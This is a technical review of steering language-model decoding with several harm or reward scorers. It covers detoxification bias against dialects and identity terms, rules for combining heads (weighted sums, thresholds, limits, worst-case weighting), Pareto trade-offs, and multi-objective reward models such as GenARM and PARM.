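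Toxicity is harder to reduce when the prompt itself is toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. PPLM cut the toxic rate from 44 to 25 per cent on non-toxic prompts, but only from 87 to 76 per cent on toxic ones. Filtering, in which a separate classifier chose among up to four continuations, cut the rates to 5 and 31 per cent respectively. RAD's results come entirely from non-toxic prompts, so they probably overstate how well it reduces toxicity overall.

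### Identity terms and dialects

A reward model can lower toxicity scores by making a language model avoid text by or about certain groups of people. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with GPT-2 Medium and several steering methods, including PPLM and GeDi, trained on Jigsaw's comments. They collected harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Then they measured how much steering lowered the probability the model assigned to these tweets.

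With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at the strongest setting tested. Some of the general rise comes from applying models trained on news comments to tweets, but that can't easily explain why the gap kept growing as the steering weight increased.

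Crowd workers also noticed the difference when Xu and colleagues asked them to compare steered and unsteered continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect.

The cause is mostly the labels, which are skewed against African-American English as well as against identity terms. Annotators who don't know the dialect tend to misread it as rude. When Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents from a model's training data, the model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially African-American English and text about marginalized groups.

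Neither RAD paper reports how often steered text mentions such groups. Since RAD learns from the same Jigsaw comments, it probably has the same bias, and the steering weight would magnify it. If the toxicity head scores "Muslim" only 0.02 higher than "Christian" after a harmless prefix, the odds of "Muslim" against "Christian" fall by a factor of about 7 at β = 100 and about 400 at β = 300. If the prompt already contains the word, every candidate gets about the same penalty, so the effect largely cancels. The bias would therefore do the most harm when the language model is about to mention a group for the first time.

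RAD's fluency figures would not show this, because text that avoids a subject can be perfectly fluent. Even perplexity on existing text about a group can miss it. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps each text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. A filter that keeps only one in a hundred texts about women would raise perplexity on a 100-token text about women by less than 5 per cent. The bound applies to filtering whole texts, not to RAD, but in both cases a small change in perplexity is weak evidence that the model still writes about every group.

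### Teaching the reward model about identity

One possible remedy is to train the reward model on extra tasks. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained one shared backbone on six tasks using Jigsaw's comments. Two were to recognize toxicity and its subtypes, such as threats and insults. The other four were to recognize which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned. This might help because a network that has to represent a mention of Muslims separately from toxicity may be less likely to treat the mention as a sign of abuse.

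The six-task model classified toxicity better than a model trained on toxicity alone, with an F1 score of 0.89 compared with 0.77. The test was fairly easy, since it left out comments that only a minority of annotators had called toxic. Faal and colleagues then used the six-task model's toxicity output as the reward for training a small GPT-2 model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. Without the penalty, the model began repeating single words.

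The trained model generated 20 continuations for each of a set of Wikipedia sentence openings about different groups. The toxicity of the most toxic continuation, averaged over openings, fell from 0.499 to 0.220 for African Americans and from 0.462 to 0.214 for European Americans, which nearly closed the gap between the two. Perplexity stayed level or improved for all four racial and ethnic groups, but worsened from 71 to 95 for religion.

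These results are promising, but the main worry remains that the model may get low toxicity scores by changing the subject when a prompt mentions a group such as Muslims. Faal and colleagues did not check whether the continuations were still about the group. They also did not train a language model with the toxicity-only reward model for comparison, so the lower toxicity may come more from reinforcement learning than from the identity tasks.

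### One score and seven harms

Like RAD's, Faal and colleagues' reward model learned to recognize threats and insults, but only its toxicity output influenced the language model. All these experiments are therefore indirect evidence about separate heads. They do show that adjusting the weight on one score can control how toxic the text is. In every RAD-V and RAD-Q result reported here, a higher weight lowered toxicity, and fluency suffered only modestly until the weight was high. A threat head would be worth adding only if it could do the same for threats.

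The experiments can't show which harms went away. Without steering, 2,570 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. If 2.9 per cent of those prompts led to threats, which is the share of threats among toxic Jigsaw comments, there would be about 75 of them. At β = 50, 140 prompts still led to something toxic, so all 75 could still have led to threats. At β = 100, only 50 prompts did, so at least a third of the 75 must have stopped leading to threats, and perhaps all of them did. The share of threats in GPT-2's output may well be different, but the calculation shows that even a 98 per cent fall in the toxic rate reveals little about a rare harm.

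Troshin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt quotes a text message from a woman's attacker that begins "If I". They print the most toxic of 25 continuations at each weight β. At β = 10 it is a threat of suicide and murder, which Perspective scores at 0.86. At β = 50 it still contains "I'm going to kill you" and scores 0.89. At β = 100 the attacker talks about driving over a kerb, and the score is 0.47. At β = 300 he writes that if he ever got to meet anyone in real life, it would be her, which scores 0.24. Steering with the toxicity score has removed the violent words, but the message could easily still be a threat because it comes from her attacker.

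## Combining several heads during decoding

The third premise of the case for separate heads is that the steering weights act predictably. Whether they do depends partly on the rule that combines several harm scores into one change to each logit. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which is optimal for one precisely stated goal.

### The weighted sum

With one steering weight β_i for each harm category, the rule is

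z′(v | x) = z(v | x) − Σ_i β_i · s_i(v | x)

Suppose a language model is continuing the text "Park there again and you're", and the operator uses an insult head and a threat head. The top three candidates for the next word are "stupid", "dead" and "getting", and the last probably leads to "getting a ticket". All numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Logit | Insult score | Threat score | No steering | Insult weight 4 | Both weights 4 |
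|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 51% | 6% | 15% |
| dead | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 31% | 59% | 13% |
| getting | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19% | 36% | 72% |

An insult weight of 4 subtracts 3.2 from the logit of "stupid" and 0.4 from each of the others, leaving −1.2, 1.1 and 0.6. Their exponentials are 0.30, 3.00 and 1.82, which add up to 5.13, and dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 6, 59 and 36 per cent. The probability of the threatening token, "dead", has nearly doubled. Because probabilities must add up to 1, whatever "stupid" loses goes to the other two candidates, and "dead" gets more of it because the language model already gave it a higher probability than "getting".

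A threat weight of 4 subtracts a further 2.4 from "dead" and 0.2 from "getting". The logits are now −1.2 for "stupid", −1.3 for "dead" and 0.4 for "getting", which give probabilities of 15, 13 and 72 per cent. The harmless token, "getting", has become the most likely, but "stupid" has risen from 6 to 15 per cent, so the threat weight has partly undone the effect of the insult weight.

The average score at this step is the sum of each candidate's score multiplied by its probability. The average insult score falls from 0.45 to 0.14 with the first weight, then rises to 0.20 with the second. The average threat score rises from 0.19 to 0.37, then falls to 0.12.

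Calculus gives a general rule for such changes. For a fixed prefix, a small increase in β_i changes the average score of head j at the rate

−Cov(s_i, s_j)

where the covariance is over the candidates, with their current steered probabilities. For a head's effect on its own score, the covariance becomes the variance, which is never negative. Raising the threat weight therefore cannot raise the average threat score at that step, which is good support for the third premise. For another head, the effect can go either way. Insult and threat scores have a negative covariance in the example, since the insulting candidate isn't threatening and the threatening one is barely insulting, so suppressing insults increases threats.

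The guarantee applies only to a single decoding step and to the heads' predictions. Over a whole text, steering also changes which prefixes come up later, and a head's predictions may be wrong.

### Why expected harms add up

Mudgal and colleagues derive the guided decoding formula from a goal for each token, and their derivation extends easily to several harms. Let p be the language model's original next-token probabilities and π the steered ones. The goal is to choose π to maximize

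J(π) = β · [Σ_v π(v | x) · V(x, v) − V(x)] − KL(π ‖ p)

V is the value function, the expected reward of the finished text if the unsteered language model writes the rest. The bracket is the expected gain from choosing the next token with π instead of p. KL(π ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over tokens of π · log(π / p). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more, so it penalizes changes to the language model's output.

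The solution takes three steps. V(x) is the same whatever π is, so one can leave it out. The remaining terms combine into

Σ_v π(v | x) · log[p(v | x) · e^(β·V(x, v)) / π(v | x)]

Let q(v | x) = p(v | x) · e^(β·V(x, v)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The expression becomes −KL(π ‖ q) + log Z. Since the divergence is never negative and Z doesn't depend on π, π = q maximizes it. This is the same as adding β · V(x, v) to the logit for each v.

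With several harms, the reward of a finished text is minus the weighted sum of its harm labels, −Σ_i β_i · y_i. The overall strength can stay at 1 because the β_i already include it. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the harms are not independent, so the value function is minus the weighted sum of the expected harms. The weighted sum of separate heads is then the exact solution if each head predicts the expected harm in its category.

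Real heads meet this condition only roughly, since a head trained on Jigsaw data predicts how news commenters would finish the text. Mudgal and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by training a scorer for one Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, and using it to steer the larger PaLM 2-XS. This worked about as well as sampling several complete answers and keeping the best. The result is encouraging, but two models from the same family probably differ much less than a chatbot and a news site's commenters do.

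#### A goal for the whole text

Reinforcement learning usually sets its goal for whole texts, balancing the expected reward of the finished text against the divergence between the old and new distributions over texts. The same algebra shows that the best distribution multiplies the original probability of each text by the exponential of its reward. To sample from it one token at a time, one has to add the following to each candidate's logit:

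log E[e^(−Σ_i β_i·y_i)]

The expectation is over the unsteered continuations after that candidate. It is a product of separate terms, one for each harm, only if the harms are independent given the prefix and the candidate, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

Suppose that after candidate A, half of all continuations are both insulting and threatening, and the other half are harmless. After candidate B, half are only insulting and the other half are only threatening. Each label is 0 or 1, and both steering weights are 4.

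| Calculation | Added to logit of A | Added to logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of expected harms | −4 | −4 |
| Exact value for the whole-text goal | −0.69 | −4 |
| Exponential values computed per harm, then added | −1.35 | −1.35 |

The whole-text goal multiplies the odds of A against B by about 27, because A has harmless continuations that later steering can select. Separate heads can't distinguish A from B, since each harm occurs in half of the continuations of both. A head trained on the exponential of the combined reward could distinguish them, but only for one particular set of weights, so the operator could no longer change the weights.

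Yang and Klein's method, which adds log-probabilities from several predictors, is a special case of the whole-text goal. If a text's reward is 0 when it has the desired attribute and −∞ when it doesn't, the exponential of the reward is 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of the attribute. This is why adding the log-probabilities requires independence, while adding expected harms does not.

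The token-level goal avoids the independence assumption by being short-sighted. At each step it values a candidate as if steering would stop immediately afterwards.

### One scorer with two heads

Mudgal and colleagues also ran an experiment with two rewards, one for helpful and harmless replies and one for long replies. According to the preprint, their scorer was a single network with a head for each reward, and they trained both heads at the same time.

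The system used the heads to choose among blocks of text, not to change the logits of single tokens. The language model sampled several candidate blocks, the scorer rated each one, and the system kept the highest-scoring block before continuing. Including a length reward in the total made the replies longer, but a larger language model acting as judge preferred them less often for helpfulness and harmlessness. The balance among the rewards could be changed during generation without further training.

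This is direct evidence that two heads on a shared backbone can steer generation together and that their weights shift the output in the intended directions. However, the two rewards were much easier to separate than two kinds of harm, because one of them was length, which every text has and which is easy to measure. Helpfulness and harmlessness, which people might well want to weigh separately, shared a single head trained on preferences about both.

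In token-level steering, doubling every weight doubles every shift in the logits, so the size of the weights controls the strength of steering. When steering by blocks, only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling both weights doubles every block's total and the same block is still chosen. The strength depends on the number of blocks to choose from.

In an earlier version of the safety experiment, token-level steering showed more reasonable gains when the reward model that supplied the training rewards also judged the outputs. The gains did not appear consistently when a larger, independent reward model was the judge. Steering with a weighted sum optimizes for the heads' scores, including their errors, and each additional head adds its own errors that steering can exploit.

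In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues instead combine a set of language models during decoding, using the weights the user gives to each objective. The weights remain adjustable, but adding a harm category requires adding a language model instead of a small head.

### Penalties above a threshold

A weighted sum treats the difference between threat scores of 0.01 and 0.02 the same as the difference between 0.51 and 0.52. An operator might prefer to ignore low scores, since many small differences are noise, and penalize only the part above a threshold τ_i:

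z′(v | x) = z(v | x) − Σ_i β_i · max(0, s_i(v | x) − τ_i)

If the parking example keeps its ordinary insult penalty but has a threshold of 0.3 for threats, the threat head penalizes "dead" for 0.3 instead of 0.6 and doesn't penalize "getting". With both weights at 4, the probabilities are 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

This rule needs the baseline, the part of a head's score that depends only on the prefix. Suppose one candidate raises the threat score by 0.05 and another lowers it by 0.02. After a harmless prefix with a baseline of 0.02, their scores are 0.07 and 0, so neither is penalized at a threshold of 0.2. After a hostile prefix with a baseline of 0.30, their scores are 0.35 and 0.28, and their penalties differ by 0.07 times the steering weight. A weighted sum would steer equally strongly after both prefixes, because the baseline is the same for every candidate and cancels out.

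The threshold has to suit each head. Because threats are rare, even a well-trained threat head may output only about 0.03 early in a text, so with a threshold of 0.2 it would have no effect until the threat was nearly complete. A lower threshold lets the head respond earlier but also lets through more of the noise it is meant to remove.

### Limits with adjustable multipliers

Instead of choosing a weight, an operator can choose how much harm to accept. For each category, the average score over the steered candidates must stay at or below a limit c_i:

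Σ_v π(v | x) · s_i(v | x) ≤ c_i

Among distributions that meet the limits, the system picks the one closest to the language model's own. The solution again has the form of a weighted sum, but the weights are now multipliers that the system recalculates at every step.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses this approach for rewards, with one main reward to pursue and a minimum threshold for each of the others. If a reward already exceeds its threshold, the multiplier for that threshold is zero, so the threshold doesn't affect the text.

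In the parking example, with the insult weight fixed at 4, the average threat score is 0.37. If the limit is 0.4, the threat multiplier is zero. If the limit is 0.15, a multiplier of about 3.2 is just enough to meet it. A simple way to find this number is to start at zero and repeat

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (average threat score − limit))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the average is too high and falls when it is too low.

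*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes this kind of repeated search as too computationally intensive during generation. With seven linear heads and 20 candidates, the search should require little computation, because it can reuse the same 140 scores without running either network again. It would require much more if every repetition needed new text or new scores.

Limits can also be impossible to meet. If a novelist's prompt is full of threats and all 20 candidates score above 0.4, no multiplier can bring the average down to 0.15. The search keeps raising the multiplier until the system always picks the candidate with the lowest threat score, however badly it fits the sentence. A practical system would need a maximum multiplier or a way to stop generating text.

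The finished text may exceed a limit even when the system meets it at every step, because the limit applies to a head's predictions. A predicted average of 0.15 can still include a small chance of a very serious threat.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

Both fixed weights and limits require the operator to decide in advance how much each category matters. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by improving whichever objective is doing worst. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* had earlier used a similar rule to choose among sampled responses, whereas Son and colleagues apply theirs repeatedly during generation.

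Their goal is

max_π min_w [β · Σ_i w_i · V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ p)]

The weights w_i are at least zero and add up to 1, and V_i(π) is the expected reward for objective i when the next piece of text is drawn from π. One can read the formula as a game between two players. The first chooses the weights that give the text the lowest score, which means concentrating them on the lowest rewards. The second chooses probabilities for the next piece of text that score well even under those weights.

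For any given weights, the best probabilities are the ones that the weighted sum produces. Son and colleagues prove that the order of the two choices can be reversed, so the system can find the weights first by minimizing

log Σ_v p(v | x) · e^(β·Σ_i w_i·V_i(x, v))

This problem is convex, so any minimum the search finds is the lowest one. It has only one unknown per objective, and the system can try many weights without running the language model or the scorers again. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected reward.

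In the parking example, splitting a total weight of 8 equally between insults and threats gives average scores of 0.20 for insults and 0.12 for threats. The worst-case rule moves weight to insults, which have the higher average score, until both averages are 0.16. The weights are then about 4.8 for insults and 3.2 for threats, and the candidates' probabilities are 8, 20 and 72 per cent.

#### What the experiments found

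Son and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google chat model, and trained a value function for each objective on the final rewards of the model's own responses. In most tests, the system sampled 16 blocks of 16 tokens each, calculated the worst-case weights and kept the block with the highest weighted value. A response counted as a win only if its lowest reward was higher than the lowest reward of the unsteered model's response.

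On a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method achieved the highest worst-case reward of the methods compared. In the same comparison, the plain weighted sum with equal weights did better than the method of Shi and colleagues.

When GPT-4o judged the responses, the worst-case method won 59.1 per cent of the comparisons and equal weights won 57.6 per cent. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the gap between them. The worst-case method's advantage over equal weights is therefore clearer when the reward models that defined the objectives score the responses than when an independent judge does.

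A second test used five of the attribute heads of ArmoRM, the gated reward model, as its objectives. Weighting them equally lowered the safety reward while raising the other four. The worst-case method raised the safety reward with little loss on the others. The method is most useful in cases like this, because a designer who did not expect safety to suffer would have had no reason to give it extra weight.

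Son and colleagues also tried up to ten objectives, such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. The worst-case method consistently beat equal weights, but both did worse as the number of objectives grew. Calculating the weights added little time. The worst-case method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for other block-based steering. Both were about ten times slower than the unsteered model, which took 0.32 seconds.

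They report that a low β (λ in the paper) spreads the weight across objectives, while a high β concentrates it on the worst objective. The exact solution for the parking example does the opposite. Below a total of about 1.5, all the weight goes to the insult head, because the steering is too weak to bring insults down to the level of threats. Above that, the two heads share the weight. The difference may arise because the practical algorithm starts with equal weights and makes a limited number of updates. These updates are small when β is low, so the weights would stay nearly equal.

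#### What counts as worst

The rule compares rewards across objectives, so their scales matter. Rewards learned from preferences have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every harmlessness reward leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but could make helpfulness count as the worst-served objective every time.

Jigsaw-style heads at least share a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, insults will nearly always score higher than threats because they are much more common. The rule would then act mostly on insults, even if the operator considers one threat worse than ten insults. Multiplying the threat scores by ten before comparing them would fix this, but then the operator is choosing the relative importance of the harms after all.

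### What each rule needs from the heads

| Rule | What the operator sets | Needs the baseline | Needs separate scores at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each harm | No | No |
| Penalty above a threshold | A weight and a threshold for each harm | Yes | Yes |
| Limit with a multiplier | A limit for each harm | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-served objective | One overall strength, and the scales of the scores | Yes | Yes |

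With fixed weights and raw scores, the baselines cancel and the heads can be combined into a single matrix. The other three rules need separate scores because how they treat a harm depends on its score. For the limit and worst-case rules, the baseline affects the choice of weights but cancels once the weights are set.

How a developer should test the heads depends on how the scores are combined. In a weighted sum, a threat head only needs to get the differences between candidates right. If it scores every candidate 0.1 too high, the generated text will be the same. But if the threat score has a limit of 0.15, the same error could trigger heavy steering in harmless text.

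### Why equal weights have unequal effects

With equal steering weights, heads for common harms have more influence than heads for rare ones because their scores vary more between candidates. A head's influence depends on its weight multiplied by this variation. If insult scores typically vary by 0.10 among the top candidates and threat scores by 0.01, a weight of 50 shifts the logits by about 5 for insults and 0.5 for threats.

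Part of this difference is legitimate. If the heads are accurate, small threat scores mean that threats are unlikely, and the weighted sum correctly counts them as a small part of the expected harm. The weights then represent how bad each harm is relative to the others, so a threat weight ten times the insult weight means that one threat is considered as bad as ten insults.

Poor calibration makes the meaning of a head's weight unreliable. A head is well calibrated if, for example, the texts it scores at 0.3 have an average label of 0.3. If the threat head's scores are always half what they should be, a weight of 100 has the effect of 50, and the operator can correct this by doubling the weight. But if the head is accurate for open threats and scores polite ones far too low, no single weight works for both.

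#### Counting the same harm twice

Overlapping labels also distort steering, because the toxicity and insult heads penalize many of the same words. Adding heads can therefore make steering much stronger without making it more specific. If each of two heads alone typically shifts the logits by 1, together they shift them by about 1.4 when their scores are uncorrelated and by 1.95 when the correlation is 0.9. For seven such heads, the shifts are about 2.6 and 6.7.

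Double counting does no harm if the operator plans for it. The operator can treat the toxicity weight as a base penalty and the other weights as additions to it. With weights of 20 for toxicity, 10 for insults and 100 for threats, a text with full labels for toxicity and insult gets a penalty of 30, and one with full labels for toxicity and threat gets 120.

Setting a category's weight to zero doesn't necessarily stop the system from suppressing that category. With a toxicity weight of 20 and an insult weight of 0, the system still suppresses insults because the toxicity head responds to them. A negative insult weight could cancel this effect, but it would also reward insulting words that the toxicity head didn't detect.

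#### Putting the heads on a common scale

A simple normalization divides each score by its typical spread:

z′(v | x) = z(v | x) − Σ_i β_i · s_i(v | x) / σ_i

To find σ_i, a developer scores the top candidates for many sample prefixes, calculates the standard deviation of the scores within each prefix, and averages the results. The developer doesn't need to subtract each head's mean, since softmax would cancel it. In the earlier example, σ is 0.10 for insults and 0.01 for threats, so a normalized weight of 1 corresponds to an ordinary weight of 10 for insults and 100 for threats. Equal normalized weights now have roughly equal influence on the choice of token.

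After normalization, the weights no longer describe how bad each harm is, so a developer has to decide whether that meaning is worth giving up. Dividing by a small spread is also risky for rare harms. If most of the variation in the threat scores is noise, normalization magnifies the noise as much as the signal. The spread also depends on the sample: a threat head's scores may vary ten times as much on crime fiction as on recipes, so weights tuned on one would be badly scaled for the other.

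Recalculating σ_i at every step would adapt it to the text but cause a worse problem, because the system would steer at full strength even when there was nothing to avoid. If the candidates were "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", with threat scores of 0.001 and 0.002, the normalization would make this meaningless gap as large as one between 0.1 and 0.9.

Normalization doesn't remove double counting either. A developer could subtract from each threat score the part that the insult score predicts, for example by using s_threat − 0.5 · s_insult. But weighting this difference by 100 is the same as weighting threats by 100 and insults by −50. The system would then favour insulting candidates unless the insult score also had its own weight of at least 50.

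For reward models trained on preferences, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a different transformation. It subtracts the reward of a reference answer and then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, not a standard deviation. Subtracting the reference sets the zero point at the reference level, and the log-sigmoid makes further gains count for less. Raising a reward from 3 below the reference to the reference level adds 2.36 to u, while raising it from 3 above to 6 above adds only 0.05. A system that sums several transformed rewards therefore gains most by raising the low ones, and one very high reward can't make up for a very low one.

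The closest equivalent for a harm score between 0 and 1 is log(1 − s), if s is the probability of harm. An increase from 0.05 to 0.10 then lowers the result by 0.05, and an increase from 0.85 to 0.90 lowers it by 0.41. The system would therefore react most strongly to an increase when harm is already likely. It would also again need an accurate baseline. Jigsaw's scores are shares of annotators, which are not quite probabilities of harm.

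## Trade-offs between attributes

The third premise is that raising the weight on one harm should reduce that harm without large, unplanned changes elsewhere. In a single decoding step, raising the weight provably does not increase the harm's average score. For whole texts, the evidence has to come from experiments, most of which concern broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Pareto fronts

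Suppose an operator tries four settings of the weights on insults and threats and measures the share of generated texts that contain each harm. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Texts with insults | Texts with threats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 7% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 2% |
| D | 9% | 8% |

B beats D on both attributes, so there is no reason to choose D. None of A, B and C beats another on both, so they form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Which of them is best depends on how bad the operator considers each harm.

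A weighted sum never selects B. If insults have weight w and threats have weight 1 − w, the totals are 10 − 8w for A, 7 for B and 2 + 8w for C. A and C both total 6 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them totals less. This is because B lies in a dent in the front, on the higher-harm side of the straight line from A to C. If B had 5 per cent of each harm, it would have the lowest total for every w between 0.375 and 0.625. Minimizing insults while limiting threats to 8 per cent would select B even in the dent, and so would minimizing the higher of the two rates.

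The dent matters less if the operator can mix settings. Using A for half of the texts and C for the other half would give 6 per cent insults and 6 per cent threats, which is better than B. Guided decoding mixes at every step, because it sets probabilities for tokens instead of choosing one. The average scores that such mixtures can reach form a set without dents, and the penalty for departing from the language model's probabilities adds none. At a single step, a weighted sum can therefore reach every optimal trade-off between the heads' scores, except extremes that would need an infinite weight. This is not guaranteed for finished texts, and a weighted sum can still miss some trade-offs when a system must pick one block of text or train one set of parameters.

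Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, provide data for a real Pareto front. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, each with a different split of weight between helpfulness and harmlessness. One reward model then scored 700 answers from each version for helpfulness, and another scored them for harm. The last column of the table is derived from these scores.

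| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | No |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | No |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 | Yes |

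Helpfulness and harm both rise from one end of the table to the other, so there is a trade-off. But the version with weight 0.7 is less helpful and more harmful than the one with 0.6. Each version was trained only once, so chance in training is a likely cause. Steering weights applied during decoding avoid this noise, because changing a weight leaves both networks the same.

This front also curves inward around weight 0.6. Sending 63 per cent of prompts to the version with weight 1 and the rest to the version with weight 0 would give the same average helpfulness as weight 0.6, 4.47, but an average harm of only 7.4. Few operators would want this, since most users would get the least careful version and a good average can hide very bad individual answers.

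### Conflict depends on the prompt

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for help with insurance fraud. The system suggests exaggerating claims and inventing an identity when all the weight is on helpfulness, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advises submitting accurate claims and asking a lawyer, which is safe but isn't what the user wanted.

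Other attributes usually move together. People label most insulting texts as toxic too, so steering away from one attribute lowers the other, and the Pareto front shrinks almost to a point. If two attributes barely interact, each weight mostly changes its own attribute, although strong steering on either still makes the text less fluent.

Even attributes that usually move together can conflict on particular prompts. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* that helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.72 but disagreed in 24 per cent of samples. One of these samples had a question about what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract. A model tuned for helpfulness speculated about the player's future, while one tuned for honesty kept to the source passage.

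### One reward model per objective, or one for all

Xu and colleagues tested how well steering weights handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, GenARM, uses a separate language model as the reward model for each objective and combines the rewards in the usual weighted sum. Each reward model learns from pairs of answers to give the preferred answer a higher total log-probability, and a token's reward is its log-probability under that model.

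One study steered Alpaca-7B with two reward models of the same size, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data. GPT-4 compared the steered model's answers to 500 prompts with the unsteered model's. Varying the weight given to each reward model produced better trade-offs between attributes than Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately tuned language models, and about as good as those from reinforcement learning. The same reward models also steered the 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca.

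The two weights were on different scales, with the harmlessness weight falling from 5 to 0 as the helpfulness weight rose from 0 to 1. Using two reward models as large as the language model also roughly triples the computation per token.

Lin and colleagues replaced the separate reward models with a single one that takes a preference vector α, a list of weights that add up to 1. Recomputing billions of parameters from α would be impractical, so they keep the original parameters θ₀ and add a small correction:

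θ(α) = θ₀ + s · (B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂)

The scaling factor s is fixed. The A and B matrices are long and narrow, and W₁ and W₂ are 4 × 4. The first product, which contains W₁, is the same for every preference vector α. W₂(α) is a weighted sum of one small matrix per objective, with the weights taken from α, so the second product changes with α. Each training step draws a random α and uses it to build the parameters and to weight the objectives' losses, so one network learns many balances between the objectives.

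This resembles the way the matrices of several RAD-Q heads can be summed into a single matrix, but here the mixing happens inside the network's layers rather than after the last layer, so the reward is not a sum of separate scores. To read the harmlessness score alone, an operator would have to run the model again with all the weight on harmlessness. Adding an objective would require more training of the shared model, whereas a developer can add a head to a frozen backbone without changing the existing heads.

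Lin and colleagues compared four methods on Alpaca-7B with eleven preference vectors. One of the methods, from Shi and colleagues, averages the logits of separately tuned language models. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the Pareto front covers. The mean inner product is the average reward, with each objective weighted by its share in the preference vector.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
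|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Shi and colleagues | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

GenARM has the second-best front but the lowest inner product. A method can therefore reach good outcomes without meeting the third premise, which requires the outcomes that the operator's weights call for. Lin and colleagues attribute the low inner product to training the reward models separately, which does not coordinate their scores. The scale of the weights may also have contributed, because the harmlessness weight never exceeded 1 in this comparison, while Xu and colleagues had raised it to 5. The inner product is also an imperfect measure of how well a system follows the weights, since adding 1 to every reward raises it by 1.

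With Alpaca-65B as the language model, the hypervolumes were closer (121.73 for PARM and 114.76 for GenARM), but the inner products were still far apart (3.46 and 1.81). Lin and colleagues then added humour as a third objective and used 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to steer LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 and GenARM's was 44.38. Replacing three reward models with one cut the time to generate 512 tokens only from 48 to 39 seconds, presumably because the larger language model accounted for most of that time.

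In one of their tests, removing the part of the correction that all objectives share, and enlarging the preference-dependent part to compensate, lowered hypervolume from 113.38 to 104.42 and the inner product from 2.59 to 2.38. Sharing some parameters therefore helped on both measures, which is relevant to shared backbones.

*UniARM* argues that separate parameters for each objective can entangle the features of different objectives, so its reward model has none. The model mixes embeddings of written descriptions of the objectives, in proportions set by the preference vector, and uses the result to scale and shift features that all objectives share. The paper reports that this raised hypervolume by 18.5 per cent and the mean inner product by 30.2 per cent on the helpfulness and harmlessness task, where PARM had been the strongest earlier method.

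These results are indirect evidence against separate heads, because the more successful designs use the operator's weights inside the network, while separate heads apply them only at the end. However, none of these comparisons includes a reward model with a shared backbone and one head per objective, which might avoid some of the problems of wholly separate models.

One can also train the language model itself to follow a preference vector, either by writing the vector into the prompt or by using it to change the parameters. Lin and colleagues reject this because of the compute that fine-tuning requires.

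### Separate heads on the language model

Shen and colleagues also train a language model, but give it a separate output head for each objective. Their method, MAH-DPO, starts with one copy of the model's output layer per objective, each with small random changes. Every head computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the system averages them:

z(v | x) = Σ_i w_i · z_i(v | x), with Σ_i w_i = 1

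This is Shi and colleagues' formula, but with one backbone instead of several language models. The heads are much larger than those of a reward model. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a second head increased memory use by about 1 GB and response time by 13 per cent.

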